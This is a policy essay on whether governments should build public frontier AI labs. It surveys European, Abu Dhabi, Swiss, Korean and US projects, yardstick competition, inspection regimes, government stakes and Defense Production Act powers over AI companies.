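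The award is for a proposal, and the year of computing time has not ended. An earlier contest from the same EU-funded project, AI-BOOST, gives some idea of what to expect. Five start-ups won funding and supercomputer time to build models of at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in September 2025. It was useful to speakers of languages that the big labs serve badly, but it was far from the frontier.

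The AI Act condition comes closest to a safety rule in any of these European projects. Under the Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Regulators presume that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties already apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including Anthropic and OpenAI, so the contest's condition adds little to what EUROPA would have to do anyway. The funders could perhaps cut off EUROPA's computing time faster than a regulator could bring a case, but they could do little after the consortium had released the weights.

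### Next Frontier AI

SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, is trying to create new frontier labs rather than a model. Its Next Frontier AI Challenge has a budget of €125 million over 24 months. In the first stage, up to ten teams can each receive up to €3 million. A jury then picks up to six of them for a second stage worth up to €8 million each, and up to three of those for a final stage worth up to €15.5 million each, according to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*. A team that reaches the final stage can receive up to €26.5 million in total.

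SPRIND wants its teams to avoid competing where the big labs are already winning, so it excludes small improvements to existing designs and asks for new kinds of model, new training methods or new ways of combining agents. According to Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*, SPRIND plans to support the wider initiative for five to seven years. In July 2026 SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams: three from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. The teams hope to compete with American and Chinese labs within a decade, so five months is too soon to judge their technology.

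SPRIND has more leverage over its teams than most research funders do. For a new company with few other investors, €3 million is a lot of money, and the jury decides after each stage who gets more. SPRIND could require teams to show at each stage how they would test a dangerous model or protect its weights. But according to its published description, the jury looks for the greatest potential for breakthrough innovation. The agency's website lists two of the ten teams only as being in "stealth mode", so it is hard for outsiders to ask what rules they follow.

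This leverage would also disappear just as it became important. SPRIND takes no shares in the companies it funds. The aim is to find up to three teams that can each raise €1 billion from investors, according to Next Frontier AI (2026). If a team succeeds, SPRIND's contribution will be less than 3 per cent of the team's funding, and the agency will have no vote and no further grant that the company badly needs. The government could keep some leverage by attaching lasting duties to the original contract or by taking a small share with special voting rights. Some founders would refuse these terms, but probably few of those who had no other source of funding.

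### Why critics say that Europe still has no CERN for AI

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen likened the EU's planned AI gigafactories to a "CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens, who both sit on the board of Cairne, argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of that idea. They point out that CERN's twelve founding countries set it up to succeed.

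Most of the European projects do not count as attempts at a CERN for AI by the standards Cairne takes from CERN, such as a treaty and purely public money. The Grand Challenge gives a company-led consortium a year of computing time, and Next Frontier AI is a competition for start-ups. RAISE, another Commission project, is a virtual institute that helps scientists use AI on problems such as cancer treatment and climate change. It has €107 million, according to Digital Watch's *EU invests €107 million in RAISE for AI in science*. EFAI comes closer because several countries would share a laboratory, but it will depend on companies for much of its funding.

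EFAI is also small compared with CERN, which spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. EFAI's private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The European institute that Juijn and colleagues proposed would cost roughly thirty times EFAI's starting funding. EU governments are now negotiating their common budget for 2028–2034, and The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 scientists and business leaders, warns that anything left out of that budget will not exist before 2035. Supporters of a much larger laboratory would therefore probably need to secure its funding in these negotiations.

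More money would not by itself make Europe independent. In October 2026 the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more AI chips to the country. According to *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), researchers thought this sensible but no substitute for European control of hardware and software. They thought Europe had the best chance of catching up in specific uses of AI. The United States has some leverage over any European public lab that runs on American chips, because it can restrict their export.

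### Models from Abu Dhabi, Switzerland and South Korea

Outside the EU, some public projects have released models that can be compared with private ones. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters whose weights anyone could download. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 chips at once, using about 7 million GPU-hours. Falcon was among the best open-weight models of its day, and generally performed better than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, it answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly, against 86 per cent for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

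That was an impressive result for a small state. The institute released Falcon with an acceptable-use policy that set rules about harm for the people who used the model, but the institute would have struggled to discover what somebody was doing with a private copy.

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the AI model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters. The developers published the weights, training methods and code, and documented the data. They trained Apertus on text in more than a thousand languages and left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, including text collected before the request. They also adjusted the training to make the model less likely to reproduce long passages from its training data.

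Switzerland's Apertus was not close to frontier models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. In its developers' tests of general language ability, the larger version averaged about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta had released fourteen months before Apertus. Training the larger version took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a model that was already two and a half years old.

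The comparison with GPT-5 is harsh, because the Swiss developers were not trying to beat it. They showed that a public project can accept data restrictions that commercial labs often resist and still produce a usable model. Most of these restrictions protect copyright and privacy. They are weak evidence of how a public lab would behave if its model could help someone write a cyberattack, because a model so far behind the best ones adds little to what an attacker already has.

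South Korea's programme is more competitive. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC and Upstage, to build national foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt). It planned to drop the weaker teams at regular reviews. The government set aside about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) for chips, data and staff, and wanted models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading ones.

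LG's model came top in the first review, in January 2026. It had 236 billion parameters and, by LG's own tests, slightly outperformed a Chinese open-weight model of similar size. It scored 32 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, while the best American models scored about 50. Scores on the index are not proportional to capability, but the gap was plainly wider than the government's target allowed.

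The same review shows that a government can enforce a condition on a public AI project. The ministry required teams to develop their models independently, and it removed Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, from the programme for reusing an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver lost its public support, as a university might lose an NIH grant for breaking a rule, but remained free to build AI with its own ample funds. The rule served national independence, but the ministry could have enforced a safety-testing requirement in the same way.

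### The US Genesis Mission

The United States has a large public AI programme, the Genesis Mission, but it is not a public frontier project. President Trump created it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It connects the department's laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data with AI from private companies. Trump's order also provides for new models trained on scientific data, but these are for research in areas such as energy and materials, and the programme relies on the companies for general-purpose AI.

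Much of the support flows from AI companies to the government. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are donating $2.4 billion to the mission, largely as credits for using AI. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports a pledge made the same day, which may overlap with the $2.4 billion. This is close to the reverse of the government attaching conditions to money it gives companies. If federal scientists come to depend on donated AI, the companies will be able to withhold something the government needs.

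### Did any project reach the frontier?

None of these projects has released a model that matched the best private model of its time. Falcon 180B and LG's model did well among open-weight models but clearly trailed the leading closed ones, and Apertus was further behind.

| Project | Public support | Who builds it | Aim | Main published conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | 100 million GPU-hours a year planned; public share of the cash unclear | A new non-profit laboratory | AI beyond language models | Non-profit, open science | Opens in 2027 |
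| EUROPA | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | A consortium under Domyn | A frontier model in 24 languages | Open weights, EU control, AI Act | Chosen in June 2026 |
| Next Frontier AI | €125 million | Ten private teams | Three European frontier labs | New approaches; a jury decides who continues | Teams began work in July 2026 |
| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi government | A state research institute | A leading open-weight model | Acceptable-use policy for users | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
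| Apertus | Swiss public universities and supercomputer | The universities | An open, legally compliant model | Respect for copyright opt-outs and privacy | Level with a 2024 open-weight model |
| South Korean programme | About 530 billion won | Competing companies | 95% of leading models' performance | Independent development | Best model well behind the leaders in January 2026 |

This record suggests that a budget of a few hundred million euros buys a competent model some way behind the best. A government may still find such a model worthwhile for the expertise it gains, although the people who built Apertus or LG's model would be less help in judging the dangers of a model more capable than any they have trained. The record does not prove that a government could never reach the frontier, because none has yet tried with a budget like a leading lab's, and EFAI and Next Frontier AI are betting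 on methods that might need less money.

### Did any project use its funding to impose safety rules?

Governments have attached many conditions to these projects, but most serve openness, national control or commercial success. The Grand Challenge's AI Act requirement covers safety, though it largely repeats the law. Falcon's rules applied to users, and the Swiss developers' restrictions were mainly about data.

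This may be because the projects are so far behind. A government has little reason to demand elaborate tests for dangerous abilities in a model that is weaker than ones already on sale, and each extra requirement makes it harder to catch up. If a public project did catch up, its funders would have to introduce strict rules just when they were proudest of it and most anxious to keep its lead. Agreeing on those rules now would be easier. For example, the Commission could have given EUROPA computing time only if outside experts were allowed to test the model before its release, and SPRIND could still require a similar test before its final stage. Such rules would be a small burden and would give officials some practice in enforcing them.

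## Leverage gained without compelling private companies

A government could open a frontier lab without taking over its private competitors or barring them from frontier work. Existing public projects, such as EFAI, all work this way. Supporters hope that a public lab would still influence private companies, perhaps by setting an example or by making the government a better-informed regulator and a tougher customer. Companies would not have to respond, so this influence would depend on whether they had a reason to.

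### Rules for the government's own lab

The most direct gain is control of the public lab. If a public lab had found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026, the government could have ordered a pause instead of requesting one, and dismissed a director who refused. However, the government would have to fund the whole lab, and private labs could carry on as before.

Even this control can weaken, as it did at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that the US government has owned since 1933 and that supplies ten million people in seven states. Its creators expected Congress to steer it through funding, the president to steer it through board appointments, and local communities to have a say in its aims. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) traces how these controls eroded. Amendments in 1959 and 1998 made the TVA pay for its own operations, so Congress could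 no longer influence it by withholding funds. Congress's 2005 changes, intended to make the TVA run more like a private company, left the board and the president less able to steer it.

The Biden administration later set a goal of 100 per cent clean electricity by 2035, but it could not get the TVA to build more wind and solar power. The TVA instead planned one of the country's largest expansions of gas power, despite appeals from the White House and members of Congress. In April 2025 President Trump fired two board members, which left the board without the quorum it needed to make decisions. The TVA's power is cheaper and cleaner than that of private companies in the region, but the utility is a poor instrument of federal energy policy.

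If the European institute that Petropoulos and colleagues propose could eventually fund itself by selling licences and renting out compute, its member countries would lose leverage over it, as Congress did over the TVA. They could guard against this by writing safety duties into the founding agreement and requiring a regular vote on part of the budget. Welton and colleagues recommend similar changes for the TVA, including a stronger board and probably some return to congressional funding.

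### Conditions for companies that use the project

A public AI project could copy the NIH rule that covers all of a university's recombinant research, whoever pays for it. A company that wanted to use the project's facilities would have to follow its safety rules in all its frontier work, including on models it trained with its own money.

The government would need to offer something that companies cannot easily buy. Compute alone is unlikely to be enough. At €2 per GPU-hour, EFAI's planned allocation would be worth €200 million a year, a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Electricity and protection from foreign spies are harder to obtain. Brundage suggests that companies could share data centres where a government provides the power and physical security and each company keeps its own chips. The mutual testing in his plan could also attract companies,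 because some of the best people to examine a lab's work are its competitors' employees.

A government could also offer legal protection. Staff at frontier labs worry that working with competitors, even on safety, will attract antitrust regulators, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which cites Anthropic's request for official guidance on what the law permits. A public project could host the work and set its terms, though the guidance alone might help nearly as much. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened their models to each other for safety tests without a public project, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

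A company will join if the benefits outweigh the burden of obeying the rules. Extending the rules to all of its work adds to that burden without increasing the benefits. A university accepts such broad rules because it would struggle to replace NIH funding. A leading AI lab might decline to join, or might agree to follow the rules only inside the shared building.

The companies most willing to join would probably be those that already follow most of the rules, and weaker ones that need the compute. A project might therefore sign up four labs out of five and still miss the one that worried the government most. It would also need a way to check members' work outside the project, such as a right to send auditors, which would give a company with valuable secrets another reason not to join.

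### A public lab as a yardstick

President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the TVA to serve as a "yardstick" for private power companies. If a public utility could supply electricity cheaply, private ones would find it harder to defend high prices.

Economists later developed a formal version of this idea, called yardstick competition. When a regulator sets a monopoly's prices according to its own costs, the monopoly has little reason to cut them, because any saving soon lowers the price it may charge. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. Suppose three water companies each spend $10 a month to supply a household, and the regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the other two. If one company cuts its cost to $8, it still receives $10 and keeps the extra $2. The other two now receive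 only $9, so they lose $1 per household each month until they cut their costs too. In Shleifer's model, every firm ends up cutting its costs to the level that is best for society.

Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Yardstick Regulation* points out that the method also helps a regulator who knows much less than the company does. This benefit matters most for AI. Suppose a private lab tells officials that letting outside experts test each model before release would take three months and ruin its business. If a public lab does this in three weeks with a comparable model and publishes the cost, officials can write a three-week rule with some confidence that companies can follow it. The private lab can still object, but it can no longer credibly claim that the rule is impossible to follow.

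*Public or Private Drinking Water?* (Kosec and Wallsten, 2005), a study of every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003, provides some evidence that comparison improves safety. Systems committed fewer violations where there was more "benchmark competition" within a county, meaning that people could compare one local system with another. Ownership made little difference overall. Public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed the legal limits on contaminants, and private ones to break the rules on monitoring and reporting, but the pattern was reversed among systems serving more than 100,000 people.

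This is a correlation, and counties with many water systems may differ in other ways. Still, it lends some support to the yardstick idea and somewhat weakens the case that the yardstick has to be public. If comparison matters more than ownership, a careful private lab could set the example for the others. A public lab's one advantage would be that the government, as its owner, could order it to publish the costs and failures that a company would prefer to keep secret.

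Water companies also do much the same job under the same law. Shleifer's method requires firms to be identical, or to differ in ways that a regulator can observe and allow for. Private utilities complained that the TVA was a false yardstick because it had cheap federal capital and paid no federal income tax. An AI company could similarly say that waiting three weeks is easier for a subsidised lab with no customers. It could dismiss the data restrictions behind Apertus even more easily, because the Swiss model was far from the frontier.

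A frontier lab that ignores a public lab's example loses nothing until a regulator, a court or its customers act on the comparison, whereas a water company in Shleifer's scheme loses money automatically if it lags behind. If regulators do act, companies may respond by investing less. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) shows that yardstick competition can discourage firms from making investments that would improve their efficiency, and that it may even be best to limit what the regulator knows. An AI lab might likewise hesitate to develop an expensive safeguard if it expected officials to make the safeguard compulsory before it had recovered the cost.

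Public projects can also write the tests people use to judge private models, even without a frontier model of their own. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) gives the example of SEA-HELM, which tests models in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese and covers safety as well as language and culture. A poor score on a good public test may embarrass a company more easily than a competitor's better practices would.

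### Officials who understand the technology

People who have trained large models know which safety tests are easy to game and what records a lab ought to have, so a government that employed some of them would regulate labs better. Federal agencies have relied on contractors for technical work for years. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, expect government staff with this experience to build public systems and also to judge private ones more accurately. Private labs might behave better just because they expected someone competent to read their safety reports.

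A government can acquire much of this expertise without training a frontier model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends publicly funded institutes that would pay experts well to write and maintain difficult tests, and that would be legally independent of the companies whose models they examine. *Radical Optionality* recommends requiring labs to report to the government and protecting employees who reveal dangers. Some of the knowledge officials need is unrelated to training. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has access to classified intelligence, which no company can replicate. An official with that access may be the best person to judge whether a model would help a foreign spy service, even without having trained one.

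Running a lab could also make the government a worse regulator. Officials responsible for a public model would have a conflict of interest when regulating its competitors, and private labs would be reluctant to show them trade secrets. A government could separate its lab from its regulators, but the regulators would then learn less from the lab.

Expertise is useful only while political leaders want it. The Trump administration renamed the US government's AI testing body in June 2025, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had been used to justify "censorship and regulations". Less than a year later, the administration had gone from dismissing safety concerns to something like mild panic, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A public lab might be harder to redirect than a small testing office because it would be bigger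 and more people would depend on it, but its staff would still work for the same politicians.

### A supplier to switch to

If a government relies on one AI company, that company can raise its prices, or withhold its service because its owner dislikes a policy. Sitaraman and Pascal give the example of Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine. They argue that a public model would add competition even if only the government used it, because suppliers would know that the government could do the work itself. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also wants a public option that would act as a "counterbalance" to corporate AI without replacing it.

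The strength of this threat depends on how good the public model is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a private model saves a tax agency $10 million a year and costs $6 million, while a public model would save $7 million and cost $2.5 million. The agency would be $500,000 a year better off with the public model, so the private supplier must lower its price or offer something extra, such as access to its safety tests. If the supplier's next model saves $15 million at the same price, the agency gains $9 million a year by staying, compared with $4.5 million from the public model, and can no longer credibly threaten to leave. A public model that is a generation behind may therefore be a workable alternative for routine work but give the agency no leverage over the most advanced work, where the safety problems are greatest.

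Buyers also tend to bargain over what they can see, such as price and speed. AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* warns that frontier development is too opaque for outsiders to understand how labs decide on a model's character. An agency cannot reward a lab for careful training if it cannot tell it from good advertising. To change how a lab trains its models, the government would have to be a very large customer and make inspection of the training a term of the contract.

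A supplier could also wait for a change of government. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacked the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for a government-developed public option, and a future administration that agreed with the article could shut such a model down.

### What an extra lab does to the total risk

A safer-than-average lab can still make the world less safe if it adds to the number of labs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five private frontier labs, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent.

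If a government opens a sixth lab with half the risk, 1 per cent, the chance that all six avoid a catastrophe is 0.98⁵ × 0.99, or about 89.5 per cent, and the total risk rises to about 10.5 per cent. If the public lab instead replaces one of the private labs, the total risk falls to about 8.7 per cent.

| Invented case | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five private labs at 2% each | 9.6% |
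| The same five, plus a public lab at 1% | 10.5% |
| Four private labs at 2%, plus a public lab at 1% | 8.7% |
| Five private labs at 1.8%, plus a public lab at 1% | 9.6% |
| Five private labs at 1.5%, plus a public lab at 1% | 8.2% |

The added lab reduces the total risk only if it also makes the private labs safer. To break even, each private lab's risk *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)⁵ × 0.99 = 0.98⁵, which gives about 1.8 per cent, a reduction of about a tenth. That seems a modest change for a good example or a well-informed regulator to bring about. But if only one of the five labs responded, it would have to cut its risk by almost half, to about 1 per cent. And if the new competitor led the private labs to hurry, their risk could go up.

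The example's assumption that labs fail independently is doubtful, because labs copy one another's methods and the same mistake could affect several of them. If their failures are linked, the sixth lab would add less risk than the example suggests, since it would sometimes fail in a year when another lab would have failed anyway. A public lab well behind the frontier might add almost no risk, but it would also be a poor yardstick and a weak alternative supplier. Adding a public lab improves safety only if it changes the other labs, and it is unlikely to do that unless it is fairly close to the frontier.

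### Inspectors instead of a laboratory?

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, which called a CERN for AI a distraction, argues that if the benefit has to come from changing private labs, a government might do better to regulate them directly. If enforcement is the bottleneck, as its author believes, a research centre without power over companies would not change their incentives. A new public lab would also probably be two or three generations behind.

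The treaty proposed in the essay would set red lines, limits that no developer may cross. The inspection agency would follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards, supports inspections and coordinates help in emergencies, while national governments turn its standards into law. The essay argues that red lines already have political support. Nobel laureates and former heads of state back the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety began with two other organisations, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies have all called for international oversight. Governments can start before they settle every technical detail. The EU passed its AI Act before it had defined all the thresholds, and countries agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer before they adopted detailed controls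 in the Montreal Protocol.

With the invented numbers above, this approach lowers the total risk more than replacing one private lab with a public one. If inspectors reduced the risk at each of the five private labs from 2 to 1.5 per cent, the total would fall to about 7.3 per cent, and there would be no sixth lab to add to it. Inspectors would also have relatively few places to visit. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

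Supporters of a laboratory can reply that inspectors need technical skill. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns this without seeing what the chip is computing. Designing such checks and recognising attempts to evade them takes expertise, and judging whether a company's safety tests are valid is harder still. But an agency could hire people with this experience from companies or train them at a testing institute, for far less than the cost of a frontier lab.

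A stronger reply is that some safety research needs frontier models. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government needs its own AI capabilities so that public employees and independent researchers can build and test frontier models. Brundage observes that people who study the inner workings of AI currently either use open models, which are somewhat behind, or work inside the companies. He thinks outsiders could study the best models through specially designed connections or by visiting the lab. A government could require companies to allow this. *Position* (2025) proposes that frontier labs release small "analog" versions of their models for research, and puts the cost of deriving one from a frontier model at about $12,290. An analog would be useful for many experiments, though it might lack the abilities that make the full model dangerous.

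Researchers with access to a finished model can test it, but they cannot change how the lab trained it and see whether the result is safer. If such experiments work only at full scale, someone has to pay for a frontier training run mainly to gain knowledge, and a private lab has little reason to do this for outsiders. This is probably the best argument for a public frontier lab that has no power over private ones, but it depends on the public lab sharing what it learns and on other labs having some reason to use it.

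An "IAEA for AI" would not solve the problem of enforcement by itself. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the IAEA can inspect a country and report it, but cannot punish it. When the IAEA found that Iran had a secret nuclear programme in violation of its treaty obligations, it reported Iran to the UN Security Council. The resulting sanctions led to a deal that limited the programme, but the United States' withdrawal in 2018 badly weakened the deal. The agency that polices chemical weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and holds a veto. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (Brundage) likewise concludes that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. The essay is right that enforcement is scarce, but inspectors can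 only supply evidence for governments to act on.

A domestic inspectorate would have an easier task than an international one, because a national government can fine a company or shut it down without Security Council approval. But neither a domestic inspectorate nor a domestic public lab would constrain foreign labs.

Belfield wants both inspectors and a laboratory. Alongside his allied partnership, he proposes an international agency that would promote research and inspect data centres. If governments lack the money or political attention for both, the inspectors should probably come first. They would act on the labs that already exist, and a public lab would have more influence if a regulator could require others to follow its example. Governments that wanted to forbid frontier work outside a joint laboratory would need inspectors anyway because they would have to detect unauthorised projects,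 as Wasil points out.

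## Taking over private labs or barring them from frontier work

A public lab's safety rules bind the whole field only if little frontier work happens elsewhere. Many designs therefore include absorption, which brings existing private labs into the public project, or exclusivity, which allows only the public project to do frontier work. Either would also avoid the risk of adding another lab.

The US government's powers matter most here because the leading labs are American. The government could begin with offers that companies are free to refuse, and could go as far as passing a law that takes a company from its owners.

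### Contracts and voluntary mergers

A contract gives the government only as much control as the company will agree to. Under ordinary procurement law, an agency can require safety tests, inspections or a guarded site as part of the contract. But the company can set terms too. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add the words "any lawful use" to all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions.

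The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic, but that was a weak threat because the contract was worth at most $200 million, about a day of the company's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth instead threatened to compel the company under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped that threat days later and turned to formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and banning it across the government. According to Lawfare's analysis, the designation went beyond what the statute allows. Anthropic wanted to keep the safety limits and the government wanted them removed, so more government leverage would have meant fewer limits.

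A voluntary merger would give the government more control than a contract, because the staff, chips and model weights would be inside a project whose rules the government had helped write. Directors and shareholders would have to approve the merger. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and states and private companies can sue under it even if the federal government does not. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that make a voluntary agreement under government supervision gain a defence against antitrust claims. That could protect a shared safety programme, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to allow a permanent merger of the industry's leaders.

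A merger also would not prevent new competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own lab. Researchers who disliked a merged project could do the same, unless the law or a shortage of chips stopped them.

### Government shareholdings

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make Americans partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His argument later that month was also about money (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In early July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon 2026) described Sam Altman's idea that each leading AI company should hand over 5 per cent of its equity.

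Accounts differ on whether Anthropic has discussed a government stake in the company. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

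On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, as his Senate office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Congress has not passed the bill.

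Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) separates Sanders's two aims, democratic control of AI companies and a public share of their wealth. A government can easily get a share of the wealth without control. Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI companies*, mentions two stakes that the Trump administration had already taken. The government acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel but no seat on the board, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel it took a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

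A 5 per cent stake in a frontier lab, like the stake in Intel, would give the government little control. If the government had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI when the NSA wanted a pause in cryptography research, it could have put the question to a shareholder vote, but the other shareholders could have outvoted it. A golden share that let officials veto a model's release until outside experts had tested it would give the government real power over safety, even without a financial stake. But Nippon Steel accepted the golden share to win approval for its takeover of US Steel, and a government would need something equally valuable to withhold from a lab.

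Sanders's plan would give the government more power, though perhaps less than owning half the shares suggests. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposes equal representation on each company's board, so that the government could block harmful decisions. With half the votes, the government could block any proposal that needs the board's approval, but it could not make managers stop something they had already started, because an order to stop also needs a majority. The commission could solve this by getting each board to require its approval for every large training run. The commission would then have a blocking vote in every large American lab, and could demand the same safety tests from all without building a lab of its own.

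Ownership would also give the government a reason to regulate the companies less strictly. Abdullahi (2026) notes the potential for regulatory conflicts in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Sanders's office values the proposed fund at $7 trillion and suggests paying out 5 per cent a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If a new safety rule cut the companies' share prices by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's annual payment would fall by about $100. Officials would have to defend that loss to voters, who could see it much more easily than the accident the rule might have prevented.

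### Chips and data centres

Frontier training takes so much compute that a government could stop a lab by controlling the supply of chips, without owning any part of the company. The least coercive way is to buy up the newest chips in advance, as Belfield's partnership would. This requires only money and manufacturers willing to sell.

The Defense Production Act may offer a harsher option, because it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president might use it to claim so much compute for a public project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The effect would be close to nationalisation, although the companies would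 keep their owners. She adds that people disagree about whether this would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Restricting labs' access to chips is a crude form of control. A lab without chips cannot train a dangerous model, but it also cannot run safety experiments, and officials learn nothing about how the lab works. The restrictions are also slow to take effect, because labs and cloud companies already have huge data centres full of chips, some of them abroad.

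Diverting a lab's chip orders to a public project could be cheap, however, because the government might not have to compensate the lab. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a favourable price when the government requisitioned the manufacturer's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. The government would have to pay if it took over a data centre that the lab already owned.

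### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Agencies routinely use the Defense Production Act's mildest power, which puts government orders at the front of a supplier's queue. The Act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, but this power is largely untested. The Biden administration used the Act's separate information-gathering power to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. A later order rescinded that requirement.

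Rozenshtein considers two demands that Hegseth might have made of Anthropic. The first was to supply Claude without the contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it had never sold such a product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's very broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. The second demand was to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself. That looks much more like ordering a new product, and by default the regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Courts have also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. If choosing how to train a model is a form of expression, compulsory retraining might also violate the First Amendment.

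A government that wanted more safety would face the same legal problems. An order to retrain a model so that it refused to help with code-breaking would also look like an order for a new product. An order to stop a line of research would fit the Act even less well, because Congress wrote it to make companies produce things. The nearest substitute is probably the allocation power, which officials could use to assign the chips to other work.

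The threat of an order may be more useful than the order itself. Defying an order can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expected that Anthropic, if it resisted, would comply under protest and immediately challenge the order in court. Hegseth did not need to win that case if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. The threat apparently did not change it enough, since the administration moved on to other penalties within days.

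Congress must also renew the Act regularly. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House bill proposed extending them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). At least some of the law is evidently still in force, since the administration announced in October that it would use the Act to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). But the Act no longer includes the power to requisition property, which would be the most useful one for absorbing a lab. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

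### Nationalisation and its price

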